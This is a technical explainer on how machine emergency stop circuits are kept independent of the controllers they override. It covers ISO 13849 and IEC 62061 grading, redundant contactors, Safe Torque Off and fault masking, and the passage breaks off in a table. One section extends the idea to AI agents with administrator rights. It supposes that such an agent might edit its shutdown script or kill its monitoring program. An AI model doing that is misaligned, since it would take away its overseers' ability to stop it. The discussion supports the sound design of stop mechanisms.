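# Independence of machine safety stop functions from the control logic they override

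## Machine stop functions and the meaning of independence

A stop function ends the dangerous movement of a machine. The red emergency stop button triggers one, and so does the switch that halts a motor when someone opens a guard. Engineers call such a function a safety function if its failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. Under machinery safety standards, it should work even when the machine's main controller has failed. The usual word for this property is independence, which in practice covers several requirements. The question of independence now also arises for AI models that run commands on computers, because the software that should stop such a model may run on a computer that the model administers.

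### A press with a crashed controller

In one example, a motor drives the heavy ram of an electric press down onto a die to stamp sheet metal, and an operator feeds the blanks in by hand. The main controller, the hardware and software that run the press's normal operation, reads the ram's position and switches the motor on and off. Halfway through a stroke, the controller's program crashes. The output that keeps the motor running stays in its last state, so the ram keeps moving, and the operator hits the emergency stop.

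What happens next depends on the wiring. If the button only sends a signal to an input of the main controller, nothing happens, because the program that should read that input is no longer running. If the button instead opens the circuit that holds a contactor closed, the machine stops without any action by the crashed controller. The contactor, an electrically operated switch in the motor's supply, opens and cuts power to the motor, and a spring-loaded brake that needs power to stay released closes on the shaft.

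The stop path is everything that must work for the ram to stop, and it has three parts. The input registers the demand to stop. Here it is the button, but on other machines it may be a guard switch or a light curtain (a row of beams that detects a hand). The logic evaluates the signal, though in the simplest press it is just the wiring. The power switching cuts off the energy, using a contactor for a motor or a valve for a hydraulic cylinder. ISO 13850, the emergency stop volume of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), has the same division into input, processing and output elements. A guide from the French occupational safety institute INRS, *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function* (Baudoin and Bello, 2014), gives the example of a light curtain, a safety logic unit and a fail-safe double valve. The parts are in series, so if any one fails, the stop function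 fails. Even a separate, flawless logic unit cannot stop the ram if the contactor has welded shut, so designers also have the circuit check that the contactor opened before permitting a restart.

The stop path has to bring the machine to a safe state, which for the press means a ram at rest and a motor without power. Designers usually do this by removing energy, which the current draft of ISO 13849-2, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists as a basic safety principle. Many faults, such as a cut wire or a blown fuse, then also stop the machine because they remove power. But a clamp that loses power may drop the workpiece, and a press ram without a brake may fall under its own weight. ISO 13850 therefore allows equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes to keep operating during an emergency stop.

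The crash could be a random failure, such as a memory chip wearing out. Engineers can estimate how often random failures happen, but not predict when. The draft of ISO 13849-2 has a new part on one type of random failure, soft errors, in which a stored bit flips without lasting damage to the chip. The crash could also be a systematic failure, such as a programming mistake that brings the program down whenever two signals arrive in the same millisecond. Systematic failures are built in through the design, specification or software, and they recur whenever the same conditions do.

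If a memory chip fails in one controller, a second controller of the same type will probably keep working. But if a program fault crashes the first, the second will crash at the same moment, because it runs the same program on the same inputs. One solution is to build the two controllers differently, which engineers call diverse redundancy. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine whose logic is built this way.

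### The family of standards

The five standards most relevant here are all titled *Safety of machinery*, so engineers refer to them by number. ISO 12100, the part of ISO's *Safety of machinery* on general principles, supplies the basic terms and the method for assessing and reducing risk. A successor to the 2010 edition is in draft, and the German notice of it, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), invited comments until 14 September 2026. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop for all types of energy and refers designers of electrical versions to IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. ISO 13849-1, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), sets out how to design and grade the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. IEC 62061, now in the consolidated version of IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), serves the same purpose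 by another method, and IEC notes that both are intended to achieve the same risk reduction. It belongs to the framework of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and leaves the design of complex programmable parts such as microcontroller boards to that standard. ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by Performance Level and IEC 62061 by Safety Integrity Level. A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over these general ones.

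IEC 60204-1 also defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and cuts the power once it has come to rest. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Clause 5.2.2.2 of ISO 13849-1:2023 covers safety-related stops in general, and the European adoption, CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2023), links that clause to all three categories.

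### Four meanings of independence

An engineer who calls the stop on the press independent may mean that it works whatever state the controller is in. The controller may have crashed, be stuck in a loop, be restarting after an update, or be running correctly on a wrong sensor reading. Clause 4.1.1.2 of ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to be "available and operational at all times", and the standard's definition of an emergency includes one that arises from the failure of any part of the machine. Because the main controller is part of the machine, the two passages together rule out an emergency stop that needs the main controller to be working properly.

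Independence can also mean that the stop overrides the controller's commands. Clause 4.1.1.2 gives the emergency stop priority over all other functions in all operating modes, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop stays in force until a person resets it. Until then no start command may take effect, and the reset itself must not start the machine. ISO adds in clause 4.1.1.6 that the person at the button should not have to think about the consequences before pressing it. These requirements concern which command takes priority. A program can apply that priority correctly for years and still leave the operator without a stop if it crashes.

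A stricter claim is that the stop shares no component with the controller. Many presses would not meet this standard. Suppose the controller switches a contactor for every production run, and the emergency stop opens the same contactor. The stop still works if the controller crashes, and it overrides every command. But ordinary switching wears the contacts, and if they weld together, neither the controller nor the emergency stop button can turn off the motor.

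The last meaning of independence concerns the channels inside the stop path. A channel is one complete route that can carry out the safety function by itself, and critical stops have two so that the function still works if one fails. The channels are independent to the extent that no single cause, such as heat, a voltage surge or a shared design error, disables both. Wen and Tan's *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (2026) describes a design whose two channels are partly independent. They run on processors with different architectures, memory organisation and timing, and each reads the stop button separately, but both processors are on the same chip. The design therefore guards against some shared software errors, but physical damage to the chip could still disable both channels. ISO 13849-1 has an annex on measures against such common causes, and the first measure it describes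 is separation, according to the clause-by-clause comparison in IBF's *Neue Norm EN ISO 13849-1:2023*. Engineers use the beta factor to estimate the remaining share of joint failures.

The four meanings come apart in quite ordinary designs:

| Stop on the press | Works after a controller crash | Overrides the controller | Shares no component with it | Channels share no cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
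| Button wired to an input of the main controller | No | Yes, while the program runs | No | Only one channel |
| Button opens the contactor that the controller also switches | Yes | Yes | No | Only one channel |
| Two identical safety relays, each with a contactor of its own, in one cabinet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: heat or a design error can disable both |

### Whether the standards forbid shared hardware

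According to the introduction to ISO 13849-1:2023, safety-related parts can be separate from the machine control system "or an integral part of it", and they can also carry out operational functions. This contradicts the common belief that the standards require the safety system to be physically separate from the machine controller. The introduction to IEC 62061 describes a similar arrangement. In its typical case, opening a guard signals "the safety related parts of the machine control system" to stop the hazardous operation.

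The rule that engineers usually cite, from IEC 61508, allows one system to carry out both safety functions and ordinary ones, but its designers must treat all of the hardware and software as safety-related unless they can show that the two kinds of function are sufficiently independent. They are sufficiently independent if a failure in the ordinary functions cannot cause a dangerous failure in the safety functions. Both machinery standards build on IEC 61508. IEC 62061 cites all parts of IEC 61508 as normative references, and ISO 13849-1:2023 cites part 3, on software.

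The draft of ISO 13849-2 takes much the same position. It lists the separation of safety-related functions from other functions as a basic safety principle for both mechanical and pneumatic systems. Clause 4.2 requires designers to apply every applicable basic principle, whatever the architecture of the control system. A designer who decides that a principle does not apply must document the decision and justify it in detail. If technical reasons prevent the use of a principle, the designer may substitute another measure with the same effect. The draft wording may change, and it gives no figure for how much separation is enough, which leaves much to the judgement of the designer and the assessor.

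One entry in the draft shows an acceptable form of sharing. A valve manifold is a block of pneumatic valves that the main controller operates over a digital bus. ISO regards the manifold's communication electronics as too complex to count as "well-tried", meaning that designers may rely on a component because of its construction and record. The manifold can still qualify if shutting off its power supply puts the valves in a safe state, the designer can rule out a stray connection between the power supply and the control bus, and the valves themselves are well-tried. The controller and the stop then use the same valves, but the stop acts by cutting the power supply, and no signal on the bus can keep the valves energised without it.

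Even where the standards permit a shared controller, its whole program becomes safety software if the designers of the press cannot show that the safety and non-safety parts are separate. That includes the part that counts finished pieces, so a small change to the piece counter would have to meet the requirements in IEC 62061 for the design, coding, testing and modification of safety software. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to keep safety functions apart from ordinary control, which may be where the belief that sharing is banned comes from.

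### The AI case

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, write files and call other services. The equivalent of a machine's main controller is the model together with the software that carries out its actions. As in a machine, the stop path has an input, such as an operator's command or an alarm from a monitoring program. Its logic is the program that decides what to shut down. The equivalent of power switching is whatever removes the agent's ability to act, for instance by ending its process or cutting power to the server.

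The difficult case is an agent with administrator rights over the machines it runs on. An administrator account can change nearly any file on a computer, end nearly any program and alter the permissions of other accounts. If the stop software is on that computer, the agent may be able to edit the shutdown script or end the monitoring program. It could do so without any hostile purpose. An agent with the task of freeing up memory, for example, might end the monitoring program because it uses a lot of memory.

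The press at the start of this section has nothing like this, since its controller cannot rewire the emergency stop button. Machines whose safety controllers accept changes over a network come closer. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has a subclause on remote access, for which IBF lists no counterpart in the previous edition. Another new subclause, next to it, covers reducing the motivation to defeat safety functions, a familiar problem with operators who find a guard inconvenient. But the standard's scope excludes specific security measures, and CEN's text keeps the accompanying note that security issues can affect safety functions. IEC 62061 has a similar exclusion. The failure calculations in both standards cover parts that break and designs that contain mistakes, but not a working controller that changes its own stop path.

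The definition therefore includes how far the agent's rights extend. Some agents administer only the computer that runs their commands, while the model runs on a provider's servers. Such an agent cannot reach a stop on those servers unless it has or can obtain credentials for them.

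## How a two-channel stop circuit with monitored contactors works

A press with only one contactor loses its electrical stop if that contactor welds shut. The usual remedy is to add a second contactor in the same supply line and a check that detects the weld before the machine runs again. The circuit below closely follows an example in Wieland Electric's *Safety Manual* that can reach PL e, the highest performance level in ISO 13849-1.

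### The reference circuit

The emergency stop button has two contacts, both closed while the machine runs. A separate pair of wires connects each contact to a safety relay, a device that only evaluates such signals and switches contactors. The relay has one output for the coil of contactor K1 and another for the coil of contactor K2. The main contacts of K1 and K2 are in series in the motor's supply, so current reaches the motor only if both are closed. The main controller starts and stops the motor during production with its own switch, further along the same line.

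K1 and K2 each also have a small auxiliary contact that is closed when the contactor is off (a "normally closed" contact). The feedback loop is a wire that runs from the safety relay through both auxiliary contacts and back. The relay can switch on only if this loop is closed.

The button has positive opening contacts, also called direct opening contacts. According to Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2019), pressing such a switch always opens its contacts, even if they have welded. Rigid parts transmit the force of the operator's hand to the contacts. In a contactor, only a spring pulls the contacts apart, and it may be too weak to break a weld.

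### A normal stop and a restart

When the operator presses the button, both contacts open and both inputs of the safety relay lose their voltage. The relay opens its outputs, the coils of K1 and K2 lose current, and the contactors' springs open the main contacts. The motor loses its supply and the spring-loaded brake closes on the shaft. The main controller has no part in these steps.

To restart the press, the operator first twists the stop button to unlatch it, which closes its two contacts again but does not start the press. The operator then presses a separate start button, and the relay checks that both button channels and the feedback loop are closed. A closed feedback loop means that K1 and K2 have both dropped out. If both checks pass, the relay switches both contactors on.

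The relay also has to register a change of state at the start button. If it only checked whether the button was down, someone could wedge the button in place, and the machine would start as soon as anyone unlatched the emergency stop. Siemens calls this change-of-state requirement a monitored start and lists it as mandatory for emergency stops at PL e. Hauke and colleagues specify that where electronics are involved, the signal has to come from the release of a button that someone has already pressed. A short circuit in the wiring can easily imitate a press, but much less easily a press followed by a release.

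### What happens when a part fails

| Fault | Effect on the stop | When the circuit finds it |
|---|---|---|
| K1 has welded shut | K2 stops the motor | At the first restart after a stop |
| A wire from one button channel touches a wire from the other | The machine stops by itself | At the next test pulse |
| The two wires of one button contact touch | The other channel stops the motor | When someone next presses the button |
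| One contact inside the safety relay sticks | A second contact in series with it opens | At the first restart after a stop |
| The wire to K1's coil touches a 24-volt wire | K2 stops the motor | At the first restart after a stop |
| The controller keeps commanding "run" | None | The circuit does not find it |

If K1 welds during a shift, nobody notices at first, because K1 is supposed to be closed while the press runs. At the next stop, K2 opens and cuts power to the motor, but K1 stays closed and keeps its auxiliary contact open. The feedback loop is therefore open when the operator presses start, and the relay does not switch on. The press cannot run until someone replaces K1.

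If K2 welds after K1 but before anyone stops the machine, both channels have failed before the relay could check either one. The risk therefore depends on how often the contactors switch. In one example by Hauke and colleagues, the contactors switch about twice a month, at each start command, and the operating company has to make sure that someone presses each emergency stop button at least once a year. A single large current surge could also weld K1 and K2 at the same time, and checking at restart does not protect against that.

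Hauke and colleagues also describe a variant that reacts during the stop itself. It has one contactor and a module that monitors the contactor's main contacts for welding. If the contactor fails to open, the module trips a circuit breaker further up the supply line, which cuts power to the motor. But the breaker rarely operates in normal use, so someone has to test it by hand at regular intervals.

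A squashed cable can short a wire from one channel to a wire from the other. If these are the two wires that lead from the button back to the relay, the stop still works, because pressing the button opens both contacts and both inputs lose their voltage. But if one of the contacts later fails to open, it keeps supplying voltage to both inputs through the short, and the relay does not register the stop.

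Test pulses reveal the short before a further fault can make it dangerous. The relay supplies each channel separately and interrupts the two supplies at different times, too briefly to count as a stop. If the wiring is sound, an interruption in the supply to channel 1 also appears at input 1. If the return wires touch, voltage from channel 2 keeps input 1 energized during the interruption. The relay detects that the interruption is missing and switches off K1 and K2.

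Other methods work without pulses. The technical report ISO/TR 24119 lists one in which the two channels have opposite polarity, so a short between them short-circuits the relay's own supply and shuts the relay down. With two steady signals of the same polarity, the relay cannot distinguish a short from normal operation.

Test pulses miss one fault, a short between the two wires of the same contact. The pulses pass through the short just as they would through the contact, which is normally closed. The short is detected only when someone presses the button and one input loses its voltage while the other does not. The machine still stops, and the disagreement between the inputs prevents a restart. This is one reason to test emergency stop buttons regularly.

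**A stuck contact in the safety relay.** In a typical safety relay, each output consists of two contacts in series, one from each of two internal relays. If one contact sticks, the other still opens, and K1 and K2 drop out as usual. The stuck relay's own auxiliary contact stays open and prevents the next start.

A fault in the wiring beyond the relay is more serious. If the wire to K1's coil touches a 24-volt wire, K1 stays on regardless of what the safety relay does. K2 still stops the motor because a separate output controls it through its own wire, and the feedback loop then prevents a restart. Wieland Electric therefore requires no special protection for these wires. Siemens also shows a cheaper arrangement in which one output switches both coils. A single short to 24 volts would then hold both contactors closed, so this circuit reaches PL e only if the installer protects the wire against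 such shorts, for example by running it in its own cable duct.

If the press's program hangs with its run output on and the operator hits the emergency stop, K1 and K2 still open. The controller's own switch stays closed, but no voltage reaches it. The motor needs three closed switches, and the controller operates only one. No wire leads from the controller to the coils of K1 and K2 or to the inputs of the safety relay, so the controller's state does not affect the stop.

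The controller's command does matter at restart. If it is still "run" when the operator unlatches the button and presses start, K1 and K2 close and the ram moves at once. Designers usually program the controller to cancel its run command whenever the safety relay switches off, but a hung program will not do this. The person at the start button therefore needs a clear view of the danger zone.

Some designs give the ordinary controller limited influence over the two safety contactors. In another example by Hauke and colleagues, the controller reads a second set of contacts on the guard switches. If they reveal a fault, it can switch off both contactors through its own relay. The controller can then cause a stop that the safety module has missed, but it cannot prevent a stop that the module has triggered.

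### Why the auxiliary contact is trustworthy

The feedback loop is useful only if the auxiliary contacts reliably follow the main contacts, and in an ordinary relay they may not. Siemens' *Positively driven contact elements of contactor relays and mirror contacts* (2020) describes this failure. One contact welds while the relay is on. When the coil loses current, the welded contact stays closed, but some normally closed contacts close as well. The feedback signal then indicates that the relay is off, and the plant can start with the fault still present.

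Contactors for safety circuits have a mirror contact. IEC (2003) defines it as a normally closed auxiliary contact that cannot be closed at the same time as the main contact, even if the main contact has welded. The requirements are in Annex F of IEC 60947-4-1, the standard for power contactors. Usually, one rigid carrier moves all the contacts together, so a weld at any main contact holds the carrier back and keeps the auxiliary contact open. The gap at the open auxiliary contact must be at least 0.5 mm, according to Schaltbau's *Mirror contacts*.

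The small relays inside a safety relay follow the same rule under another standard, IEC 61810-3, where the contacts are called mechanically linked or forcibly guided. IEC's *Electromechanical elementary relays* (2015) requires that if any normally open contact fails to open when the coil loses current, none of the linked normally closed contacts may close. Likewise, if a normally closed contact fails to open when the coil is energised, none of the linked normally open contacts may close. The rule must hold for the relay's whole life, which must be at least ten million mechanical operations, even after foreseeable wear or breakage. The manufacturer must analyse how each part of the linkage could fail, and may exclude some failures with a good justification, but must always include a broken spring in the analysis.

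For contactor relays, which switch control circuits rather than motors, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (1999) sets a test that imitates a weld. The tester solders or glues shut one normally closed contact of a new relay, then energises the coil at 110% of its rated voltage so that it pulls as hard as it ever will. With the coil still energised, the tester applies an impulse of 2,500 volts across each normally open contact. If no spark jumps, the gap is at least 0.5 mm. The tester uses a new sample for each contact.

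The same document explains why push-buttons cannot have mechanically linked contacts. A coil pulls with a known maximum force, so a manufacturer can build a linkage that withstands it, but a person's push has no such limit. Safety buttons therefore use direct opening, where pushing harder helps open the contacts.

A closed mirror contact shows that the contactor's main contacts are open, but an open mirror contact doesn't prove that they are closed, because it may be dirty or have a broken wire. This suits a circuit that needs proof that the contactor is off before a start, since a broken feedback wire only prevents the restart. A short across the feedback loop is worse, because the loop then always appears closed and the relay can no longer detect welded contacts. Some safety relays therefore also check that the loop opens whenever the contactors switch on.

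The mirror contact also cannot open a welded contact. Schaltbau describes a three-pole direct-current contactor in which one welded main contact lets the other main contacts open only partway. Siemens notes that IEC 60947-4-1 advises against relying on mirror contacts as the sole safety mechanism. When K1 welds in the reference circuit, K2 stops the motor, and the mirror contact on K1 only prevents the press from restarting with one working contactor.

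On many contactors, a person can also bypass the whole circuit, without any fault, by pushing the carrier in by hand, which closes the main contacts directly. Siemens counts this as manipulation and offers auxiliary switches permanently fixed over the carrier, as well as covers that can take a seal.

### Why the press needs power to run

The reference circuit stops the press by removing energy at every step, from the button wires to the motor supply. Engineers call this de-energise to stop, or the closed-circuit current principle. If the button instead had to energise a coil to trip a switch, a broken wire to that coil would disable the stop while the press kept running normally, and nobody would know until they needed the stop. The disadvantage of de-energise to stop is that a loose terminal halts production, which can tempt people to bypass the stop.

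The principle also depends on how contactors fail. A contactor can stick in the on position, but it should not switch on without current through its coil. Hauke and colleagues cite switching on without coil current as a fault that designers may in some cases exclude from their analysis. They contrast the contactor with the transistor, which can suddenly start to conduct because of an internal defect, even without a switching signal. A single transistor in place of K1 could therefore start the motor by itself.

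### Safe Torque Off in electronic drives

Many machines now control their motors through an electronic drive, which uses transistors to vary the motor's speed. Such drives can replace K1 and K2 with a function called Safe Torque Off (STO), defined in IEC 61800-5-2, the safety standard for drives. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017) describes the drive as especially well suited to be the final link in the safety chain.

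A drive converts the mains supply to direct current, then uses six transistors to switch that current through the motor's three windings in rapid pulses. The pattern of pulses produces a rotating magnetic field, which pulls the rotor round. Without this pattern, the rotor cannot keep turning. If one transistor fails and conducts permanently while the others are off, no current flows through the motor. If two transistors connected to different windings fail in this way, the motor may receive direct current, which can jerk some types of rotor through part of a turn but cannot keep them turning. Keeping the pulses from reaching the transistors is therefore enough to prevent torque.

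A drive with STO typically has two STO inputs. ManualsLib's *Safety Function STO*, a manual for the COMBIVERT drive, describes how they work. The switching signals reach the transistors through opto-couplers, which pass a signal as light across an insulating gap. One STO input powers the opto-couplers for the three upper transistors, and the other powers those for the three lower ones. Current has to enter the motor through an upper transistor and leave through a lower one, so losing either input removes the torque.

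The rest of the stop path can stay the same. In SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept*, the emergency stop button acts on an external safety relay, which cuts off a 24-volt signal to the drive instead of the supply to two contactor coils. The drive has no mirror contacts, so its internal diagnostics have to check the two channels. The machine designer relies on the drive manufacturer for that part of the proof.

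As in the circuit with contactors, a run command from the main controller has no effect here. The drive's processor may go on calculating pulses, but they do not reach the transistors. In Lenze's *i700 with BS*, an STO demand while the controller still has the drive enabled produces an error message. To avoid the message, a programmer has to end the movement and disable the drive before the STO takes effect, so the controller's cycle time matters for avoiding the message but does not affect the stop itself.

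STO only removes torque. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that the mains voltage and the internal direct-current supply stay live, so an electrician needs a separate switch before touching the drive. The motor also coasts to a stop. On the press, the designer has to cut power to the brake separately, because the supply that holds the brake open no longer shuts off with the motor's. B&R's *overview of safety functions* lists Safe Brake Control as a separate function.

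If the motor has to slow down under power before torque is removed, the designer can add a timer. The safety relay signals the drive to brake and removes the STO signals after a fixed delay, whether or not the drive has slowed the motor. Torque removal therefore doesn't depend on the ordinary drive functions that control braking. The delay has to be short enough that the press is still acceptably safe if the drive fails to brake.

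DGUV's *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (2018) notes that cutting off the motor's energy is the simplest way to prevent movement. This is often not possible, however, when someone has to set up a machine or clear a fault while it runs. Drives therefore also offer functions such as safely limited speed, which need working safety software during the movement.

### How guard switches in series can hide a fault

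The checks in the reference circuit require the safety relay to compare its two inputs each time a switch operates. Saving on wiring can prevent the relay from doing this. Suppose a machine has two guard doors with two switches each. To avoid a separate pair of inputs for each door, the designer wires the first switch from each door in series as channel 1 and the second switch from each door in series as channel 2. Opening either door then opens both channels and stops the machine.

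Now a contact in the second switch on door 1 fails and no longer opens. If someone opens door 1 alone, channel 1 opens and channel 2 does not. The machine stops, and the relay detects the mismatch. But Wieland Electric sets out a different sequence, based on ISO/TR 24119:

1. An operator opens door 2, and both channels open correctly.
2. The operator also opens door 1. The faulty contact stays closed, but channel 2 is already open because of door 2.
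3. The operator closes door 1, then door 2. Both channels close together, and the relay permits a restart.
4. Some time later, the other switch on door 1 fails as well, for example because its lever breaks.
5. Someone opens door 1. Neither channel opens, and the machine keeps running with the door open.

ISO calls this fault masking. The operation of a healthy switch prevents the relay from detecting a faulty one, so that faults can accumulate.

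Masking can even clear a fault that the relay has already detected. If the operator opens door 1 alone, the relay detects the mismatch and the machine will not restart. The operator naturally tries the other doors. Opening and closing door 2 takes both channels through a correct cycle, which resets the fault. The machine starts again, and the operator may well conclude that door 2 had not been properly shut. ISO's report lists this kind of fault-finding as a foreseeable reason for several guards being opened together or in sequence.

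How likely this is depends on how many doors are in the chain and how often people use them. ISO/TR 24119 therefore limits the diagnostic coverage that a designer may claim, meaning the share of the dangerous failure rate that the system's own tests detect. Wieland Electric gives a simplified table:

| Doors opened more than once an hour | Other doors in the chain | Highest diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|---|
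| None | 2 to 4 | Medium (90% to under 99%) |
| None | 5 to 30 | Low (60% to under 90%) |
| None | 31 or more | None (under 60%) |
| 1 | 1 | Medium |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | Low |
| 1 | 5 or more | None |
| 2 or more | 1 or more | None |

If the designer can foresee that people will open two doors at once, the coverage counts as none, however short the chain is. Even a chain with medium coverage can reach only PL d, one grade below the reference circuit.

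Emergency stop buttons are an exception. Siemens allows them in series up to PL e because it assumes people press only one at a time. That seems reasonable for most machines, but the circuit cannot check whether people will behave this way in an emergency.

The feedback loop in the reference circuit also has contacts in series, but it does not mask faults. If a contactor fails to drop out, its auxiliary contact stays open and keeps the loop open, whatever the other contactor does. Guard switches in series can mask faults because a faulty switch stays closed when it should open, and any other open door hides this.

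The most direct remedy is to wire each door to its own inputs. The designer can also have the ordinary controller read an extra contact on every switch, as Hauke and colleagues do in their example with two guards. But Wieland Electric notes that the controller's diagnosis then becomes part of the safety function. Any later change to the controller's ordinary program must be checked for its effect on the diagnosis, and a new validation must follow.

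The rules on series connection have more weight now that they have moved from a technical report into the 2024 edition of ISO 14119, the standard for guard switches (Pilz, 2025). They are in Annex J, according to *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices*.

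## How ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 measure independence

The reference circuit can reach PL e, the highest grade in ISO 13849-1. A designer determines the grade from what the circuit does after a fault, how often its parts fail dangerously, how many of those failures it detects, and how likely one cause is to disable both channels. Only the last factor concerns the channels' independence, but in a good two-channel circuit, failures with a shared cause account for most of the remaining failure rate.

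### What each Category guarantees after a fault

ISO 13849-1 sorts control circuits into five Categories. These come from the 1996 European standard EN 954-1, which graded circuits by Category alone, without failure rates. ISO kept the Categories in the 2023 edition. The summary below follows Hauke and colleagues' explanation of the 2015 edition.

| Category | What happens after a dangerous fault | How the designer achieves this | Highest PL |
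|---|---|---|---|
| B | The stop can fail | Parts that withstand the expected stresses | b |
| 1 | The stop can fail, but such a fault is less likely | Well-tried components and principles | c |
| 2 | The stop can fail until the next test finds the fault | One channel with regular automatic tests | d |
| 3 | The stop still works after any single fault, but several undetected faults together can disable it | Usually two channels, with fault detection where reasonably practicable | e |
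| 4 | The stop still works, and the circuit finds the fault by the next demand or tolerates further faults | Two channels of high reliability with thorough fault detection | e |

A press with only one contactor can reach Category 1 at most. Adding a second contactor, K2, lets the press tolerate a single fault, as Category 3 requires. The feedback loop can raise it to Category 4.

Category 2 needs only one full channel, but its test equipment normally needs its own way to cut the power, because finding K1 welded is of little use if K1 is the only switch. Up to PL c, a warning may be enough. The tests should also run at least 100 times as often as people need the stop, unless each demand triggers a test fast enough to prevent harm.

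Hauke and colleagues add that the part that evaluates the test results must normally be outside the channel under test. One option is a separate watchdog, a timer that cuts the power if the program stops resetting it. They reject a watchdog on the same chip as the program unless the chip meets the separation rules in IEC 61508-2. They also reject a test that consists only of software and switches off the machine by a software signal. For much the same reason, two copies of a program on one computer generally do not meet Category 3, because a single hardware fault can stop both.

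ISO 13849-1 now limits the PL that each Category can reach, which makes the Categories much more like a ranking. Some engineers denied that they were a ranking at all. *Safety Related Control Systems* (2011), from the equipment supplier Scientific Technologies, called it a misconception that Category 1 gives the least protection and Category 4 the most. Its reading of the draft EN 954-1 gives a sensible way to choose components. Under that reading, Category 1 is for parts simple enough that a designer can prevent dangerous faults, such as a guard switch with direct opening. Categories 2 to 4 are for parts such as light curtains, which contain so many electronic components that the designer has to expect faults and detect them.

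### From the Category to a Performance Level

A Performance Level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 62061 use the same scale, so the two systems of grades line up:

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
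| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | Under 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour is one failure in about 1,140 years of continuous operation. For 10,000 machines running day and night, that is about nine dangerous failures a year.

The performance level (PL) that a safety function needs depends on whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they can still get out of the way. An operator who feeds a press by hand could lose a hand, reaches under the ram all day and has almost no time to react, so its stop function needs PL e.

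The PL the circuit achieves depends on its Category and three further inputs. The first is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel, which ISO 13849-1 classes as low (3 to under 10 years), medium (10 to under 30) or high (30 to 100). MTTFD is a statistical mean, not a guaranteed lifetime, so if the failure rate is constant, about 18% of channels with an MTTFD of 100 years will fail dangerously within 20 years. The parts of a channel are in series, so the designer adds their failure rates and takes the reciprocal of the sum to get the channel's MTTFD.

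Diagnostic coverage is another input. ISO 13849-1 adds a high class, from 99%, to the three used for guard switches in series. The designer averages the coverage of all the parts, giving more weight to those that fail more often, so the average can fall when a part becomes more reliable. Suppose each channel consists of one part with an MTTFD of 50 years and 99% coverage, and another with 200 years and 60%. The average coverage is 91%, which is medium. If the designer replaces the first part with one that has an MTTFD of 100 years and the same coverage, the average drops to 86%, which is low, and the calculated PFH can get worse even though the machine has improved. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge this paradox and attribute it to the coarse classes.

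Coverage also counts only if the tests happen often enough. For relay and contactor outputs, the guidance that Hauke and colleagues cite requires at least one test a month for PL e and one a year for PL d in Category 3.

The last input is a score for measures against common cause failure. With all four inputs, the designer reads the result from a bar chart, or from the table in Annex K of ISO 13849-1 for more precise values. Hauke's institute calculated the values with Markov models. Such a model includes every combination of working and failed blocks (32 for Category 2) and tracks how the probability of each changes over 20 years of use.

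### The common cause checklist

Nobody can calculate exactly how many failures two channels will share, especially before the machine exists. ISO 13849-1 therefore uses a checklist. These are the points in the 2015 edition:

| Measure against common cause failure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Diversity: channels with different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
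| Separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure, overheating and similar overloads | 15 |
| Resistance to other conditions, such as temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible failures during design | 5 |
| Training of designers in common cause failure | 5 |

ISO 13849-1 scores measures against common cause failure out of 100 points, and circuits in Categories 2, 3 and 4 need at least 65. A measure earns all of its points or none, so partly separated wiring earns nothing. For any circuit that passes, the tables in ISO 13849-1 are based on a beta factor of 2%, meaning that 2% of a channel's dangerous failures also disable the other channel. IEC 61508-6 has a longer list of measures, which designers can use to derive beta values between 0.5% and 10%. IEC 62061 also has a list of criteria,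 but the result is used to estimate beta, not only to pass or fail the design.

A design can pass without diversity or separation, because all the other measures together score exactly 65 points, which is the pass mark. Two identical contactors with their wires in the same bundle can therefore pass if the designer takes all the other measures, including protection against interference, overload and the environment. Other requirements may still rule out the shared bundle. According to Hauke and colleagues, experts chose the measures they considered particularly useful, and the resulting list is a compromise "that can be justified empirically, but not scientifically".

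### The grade of the reference circuit

K1 and K2 wear out by switching, so their lifetime depends on how often they operate. Manufacturers of such parts give a B10D value, the number of operations by which 10% of them have failed dangerously. A typical value for a contactor at its rated load is 1,300,000 operations. Suppose that K1 and K2 drop out not only in emergencies but also whenever the operator opens a guard, every three minutes, 16 hours a day and 240 days a year. That makes 76,800 operations a year. The MTTFD is then:

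MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year) = 1,300,000 / 7,680 ≈ 169 years

The factor of 0.1 is there because B10D marks the point at which a tenth of the contactors have failed. At a constant failure rate, the mean time to failure is about ten times as long.

ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD of a channel at 100 years, or at 2,500 years in Category 4. The cap prevents a designer from making up for a weak structure with very reliable parts. It also rules out absurd results, such as the MTTFD of more than 500,000 years that these contactors would have at two operations a month.

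With 100 years for each channel, the values for the contactors are:

| Version of the circuit | Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous failures per hour | PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 alone, Category 1 | None | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
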